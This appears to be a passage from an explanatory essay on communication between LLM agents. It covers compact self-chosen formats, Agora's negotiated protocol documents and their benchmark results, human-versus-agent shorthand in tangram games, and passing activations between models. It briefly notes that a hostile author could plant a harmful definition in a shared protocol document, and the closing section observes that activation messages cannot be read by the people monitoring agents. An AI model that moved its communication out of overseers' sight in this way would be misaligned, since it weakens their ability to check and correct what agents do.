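The saving of 72.7% is by far the largest of the six, but much of it comes from a wordy baseline. Two copies of GPT-4 needed only 145.2 tokens in prose on the same test, and the saving would be 35% against that baseline. Choosing a format also seems to take some skill. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the first message, the agents still saved tokens, but their scores were about the same as with prose or slightly lower.

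In one sample conversation, a short message left out a fact that the other agent needed. The question was whether two film-makers, Darren Benjamin Shepherd and Rémi Lange, are both American. In prose, the first agent said that Lange is French and asked about Shepherd, but in the format it chose for itself, it sent only "ContextCheck: Darren Benjamin Shepherd nationality?" The second agent replied that Shepherd is American and answered yes to the question. The agents then noticed that their answers differed, and the first one supplied Lange's nationality. F1 scores for final answers don't measure how often this happened.

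Chen and colleagues point out that labels such as "ContextCheck" resemble the performatives of KQML. They also made two GPT-4 agents use a KQML-like format, which took 2.4 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the formats the agents chose themselves. The scores were about equal on HotpotQA and WikiHop, but on NarrativeQA the KQML-like format scored 0.27 and the self-chosen formats 0.43. This is one of the few experiments in which the receiving agents saw performatives, but it also changed the layout of the messages, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the labels themselves.

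These models date from 2023. Later work still aims for shorter messages but leaves the model fewer choices at run time. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Optima, which trains agents to write short, readable and effective messages, and CodeAgents, which replaces prose plans with compact pseudocode and improved both accuracy and token use. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) instead limits a message's content to the minimum that later agents need in order to act, without a summary of the sender's reasoning. This cut token use substantially with little loss of performance, but it requires the sender to know what later agents will need, which the sender didn't know in Chu and Shen's test with error codes.

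### The trade-off that Agora addresses

If each pair of agents picks a format from scratch in every conversation, nothing carries over to the next one. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system in which agents negotiate a format, write it down and reuse it.

"A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models" describes a trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile system lets agents exchange many kinds of messages, an efficient one needs little computation and network traffic, and a portable one takes developers little work to support. Open Banking, a standard for exchanging bank data, is easy to implement but covers only banking. Agents built for the Semantic Web, an older project to make web data readable by programs, can describe relations between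 almost any concepts, but developers have to program them for each ontology, or formal vocabulary of concepts. Natural language covers nearly everything and needs hardly any programming, but a model has to run for every message.

With Agora, agents still face this trade-off, but they choose a method based on how often a kind of message occurs and use expensive prose only for the rare kinds. The saving therefore depends on most of the traffic being repetitive.

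### How two agents agree on a protocol

Marro and colleagues built an example in which one agent, Alice, handles bookings for guided tours in London and another, Bob, supplies weather forecasts. The two agents ran on different models, Llama-3-405B and GPT-4o.

1. Alice asks in English for the forecast for London on a certain date. Bob's model looks it up and answers in English that it will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 mm of rain.
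2. As the cost of such exchanges adds up, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol. He doesn't, so she proposes to negotiate one.
3. After a few rounds in English, they agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages. Alice will send a location and a date. Bob will return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "snowy".
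4. Each agent's model writes a routine, an ordinary program that handles its side of the exchange.
5. Alice's routine now sends each request with the document's hash, a code computed from its text. Bob's routine recognizes the hash and answers, and neither model has to run.
6. If a routine fails, or Alice has an unusual question, the two agents go back to English.

Because any change to the document changes its hash, both agents can be sure they have the same text. A third agent can download the document and use it without negotiating. An agent that rarely gets such requests can let its model answer them instead of writing a routine.

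*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols, describes the last step in more detail. When a request doesn't fit the document or a routine breaks down, the receiver returns an error with a diagnosis and advice on how to retry. The sender can correct the request, or leave out the hash and reopen the discussion in English. The agents can then revise their document and use the new version from then on. Pilots also turn to plain language when no fixed phrase fits, but they can't add a phrase to the standard afterwards.

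### What a written agreement can fix

When agents negotiate a format, most of the risk of misunderstanding falls in that one conversation. Once Alice and Bob have written "degrees Celsius" into the document, the unit is clear in every later message. Likewise, the planner and the scheduler could agree that a migration has failed if any customer records are missing, and they wouldn't have to interpret "if it fails" again.

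However, a matching hash proves only that the agents have the same text, and they may still interpret it differently. If they do, the mistake recurs in every exchange. The planner and the scheduler could disagree about what counts as a missing record, as the planner and the testing agent did. Both routines would run without an error, so nothing would prompt the agents to switch back to English.

The agreed fields can also be too narrow for a later user. Bob has no word for fog. That hardly matters to Alice, who only wants to warn customers about heavy rain, but an agent that downloaded the same document to plan flights would get a misleading answer.

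The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a similar negotiation in which the agents, after writing their programs, also agree on test data and try the programs out together. A test case with the 400 missing customers would expose the disagreement between the planner and the scheduler, but only if one of them included it. The white paper warns that negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code, and it suggests saving the results for reuse.

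### What the demonstrations cost

Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model use, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the protocol is cheaper in total from the third exchange on.

Marro and colleagues also set up a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests to 15 services for hotels, taxis, food and the like. The agents ran on three models and could share protocol documents through three databases. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. The gap widened over the run as agents accumulated documents and routines.

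Some requests passed through several agents. For a food order, the restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service asked a traffic agent about the roads. None of the agents knew the whole chain, and Marro and colleagues describe the result as an emergent protocol. However, the researchers had connected the agents by hand and told them which address belonged to which service, so the agents only had to work out how to phrase the requests.

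The network suited Agora well, since a few assistants sent most of the requests and the services were fixed. In a network where most requests are new, agents would negotiate documents that they never use again. The comparison measures only cost, so it can't show whether agents misunderstood each other less often.

### Later tests of Agora

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared Agora with A2A, ANP and ACP (IBM's Agent Communication Protocol), using the same model and tasks for all four.

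| Measure | Agora | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer a query in a stream of 1,000 | 13.14 s | 9.66 s (ACP) |
| Answers found after agents crashed and restarted, relative to before | 81% | 99% (A2A) |
| Success score on document questions | 6.27 | 9.29 (A2A) |
| Quality score on document questions (1 to 5) | 2.33 | 2.51 (A2A) |
| Security features covered, out of five | 5 | 5 (ANP) |

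Agora did worst on the first two measures, but it had little chance to save anything in these tests. For the document questions, a planner had fixed the workflow beforehand, so there was nothing to negotiate. No routine could answer the queries in the stream, so each one required a model.

Du and colleagues attribute the slow responses to the extra work of choosing and checking a routine, but this doesn't fit their own measurements well. Encoding and decoding a message with Agora took at most 34 milliseconds, even with 32 workers, while the gap in the table is about 3.5 seconds. Most of the delay must come from something else, perhaps how they set Agora up.

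This seems to be the main independent test so far. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026), which compares A2A with another protocol, still cited it in October 2026 as the closest earlier work. *LDP* (2026) presents a protocol that also lets agents negotiate the format and fall back to another if necessary, but tests the fallback only in simulation.

Sharing protocol documents also brings a security risk. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and doesn't specify which attacks it should withstand. The hash guarantees that nobody has altered a document since its author published it, but it can't detect a harmful definition that a hostile author wrote into the original.

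### How people shorten what they say

People agree on short expressions without writing anything down. In experiments by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), pairs repeatedly described tangrams, abstract figures with no obvious names. The first description of a figure tends to be long, for example "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur". Once the partner has accepted it, the speaker can shorten it, and after a few rounds both may say "the dinosaur".

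Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the two people who made it. Another pair might call the same figure "the dog", and someone who joins late may not know which figure "the dinosaur" is.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that work together for a long time also invent an efficient language without a designer's help. Pairs of GPT-5 agents played a tangram game that 42 human pairs had been recorded playing. In each round, one player described a target among 20 pieces, and the other had to find it. The players swapped roles after every correct guess. The agents kept a full record of the earlier messages and pictures.

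| Measure | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Tokens per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Turns per correct guess | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Content words per round near the end, relative to the start | about 30% | about 90% |

The agents usually succeeded, and in fewer turns than people, because their first description was detailed enough. Where people said "the batman", an agent described a lime-green crown with three prongs on a wide, low rectangle with a notch. Counting all turns, the agents used about six times as many tokens per round as people did. They also failed more often in later rounds, so their growing shared history doesn't seem to have helped.

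To test whether partners had influenced each other's wording, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by combining rounds from different pairs that had described the same shape. Human players shared far more terms with their real partners than with the artificial ones. Agents showed no clear difference, with about 98% of turns containing a shared term in both cases. This measure was so close to its maximum that it could hardly detect a partner's influence, since almost any two 59-token descriptions of the same shape will share some words. A count of how often the agents reused shared terms did show some influence, but much less than for people.

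The comparison has other weaknesses. It used a single model from August 2025, and the agents had less opportunity to develop shorthand. A session ended as soon as an agent gave away the target's label, so a pair referred to each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The agents were also not penalized for long messages, but neither were the people, who began to shorten their descriptions the second time they mentioned a piece.

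Other research that Wang and colleagues cite is consistent with their result. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models can follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions but don't shorten their own. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) got models to develop shared conventions, but only with training that rewarded both success and brevity.

### What this means for relying on shorthand

A designer who wants short messages shouldn't expect agents to develop them just by interacting repeatedly. Chen and colleagues had to ask for them, Optima trains agents to write them, and Agora's agents negotiate them explicitly.

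Shorthand that did emerge would also cause trouble in a chain of agents. If the planner and the scheduler came to call migration M-7 "the big one", the next agent wouldn't know what that meant, just as the client in Jiang and colleagues' study couldn't interpret "R07". GPT-5's long descriptions waste tokens between familiar partners, but a newcomer has a fair chance of understanding them. A protocol document can make messages both short and clear to newcomers, because anyone who receives a message can look up the definitions.

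### Exchanging internal states instead of words

A more radical proposal is for agents to communicate without words, which the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls latent communication. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers and normally turns them into words, which the receiving model turns back into numbers. With latent communication, the sender passes some of its numbers directly to the receiver, which inserts them into its own computation.

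*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that agents lose information when they communicate in human language. Many different internal states $h$ of the sender can lead to the same sentence $f(h)$, so no receiver can recover $h$ from $f(h)$ with certainty. The paper concludes that the errors build up from message to message.

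The premise is plausible, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. A message that keeps everything the decision depends on loses nothing useful, whatever else it omits, as in Ao and colleagues' analysis of chains.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had models communicate through activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. They paused the receiving model partway through its computation, replaced its activation for the last token of its prompt with the sender's, and let it continue. In one game, the sender read that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver had to name the country she was in. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the receiver was right 69% of the time when the sender wrote in English and 78% of the time when it sent activations. A single model that saw both prompts was right 84% of the time.

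They also compared the method with a debate in English between two small Llama models on seven sets of 100 questions. Exchanging activations did better on five sets, equally well on one and worse on school mathematics (64% against 75%). The largest gain was in formal logic, where the score rose from 37% to 47%, a relative increase of 27%. The method used less than a quarter of the computing that debate did. With five other pairs of models, it equalled or beat debate on the mathematics questions too. Each test involved a single transfer, so the results can't show whether errors build up more slowly along a chain of transfers.

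The method works only if developers have access to the models' internals, and companies that sell a model as an online service don't usually provide that access. If the two models' activations don't mean roughly the same thing, developers must also train a conversion between them.

The other drawback is that people can no longer read the messages. Ramesh and Li accept a trade-off between preserving information and keeping messages readable, and suggest that researchers could interpret an activation by examining what it leads the receiver to believe. Zhou and colleagues concede that natural language makes agents easier to debug and monitor, and want agents to keep using it with people. *HyLaT* (2026) combines internal states with text.

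In a handoff, a state might convey which failure the planner meant, even where the words "it fails" would not. But if it didn't, the mistake would be very hard to find. A program couldn't check the message for a missing deadline, the planner would have no readback to compare with its plan, and an engineer investigating the damaged database would find no sentence in the log explaining why nobody restored the old one.
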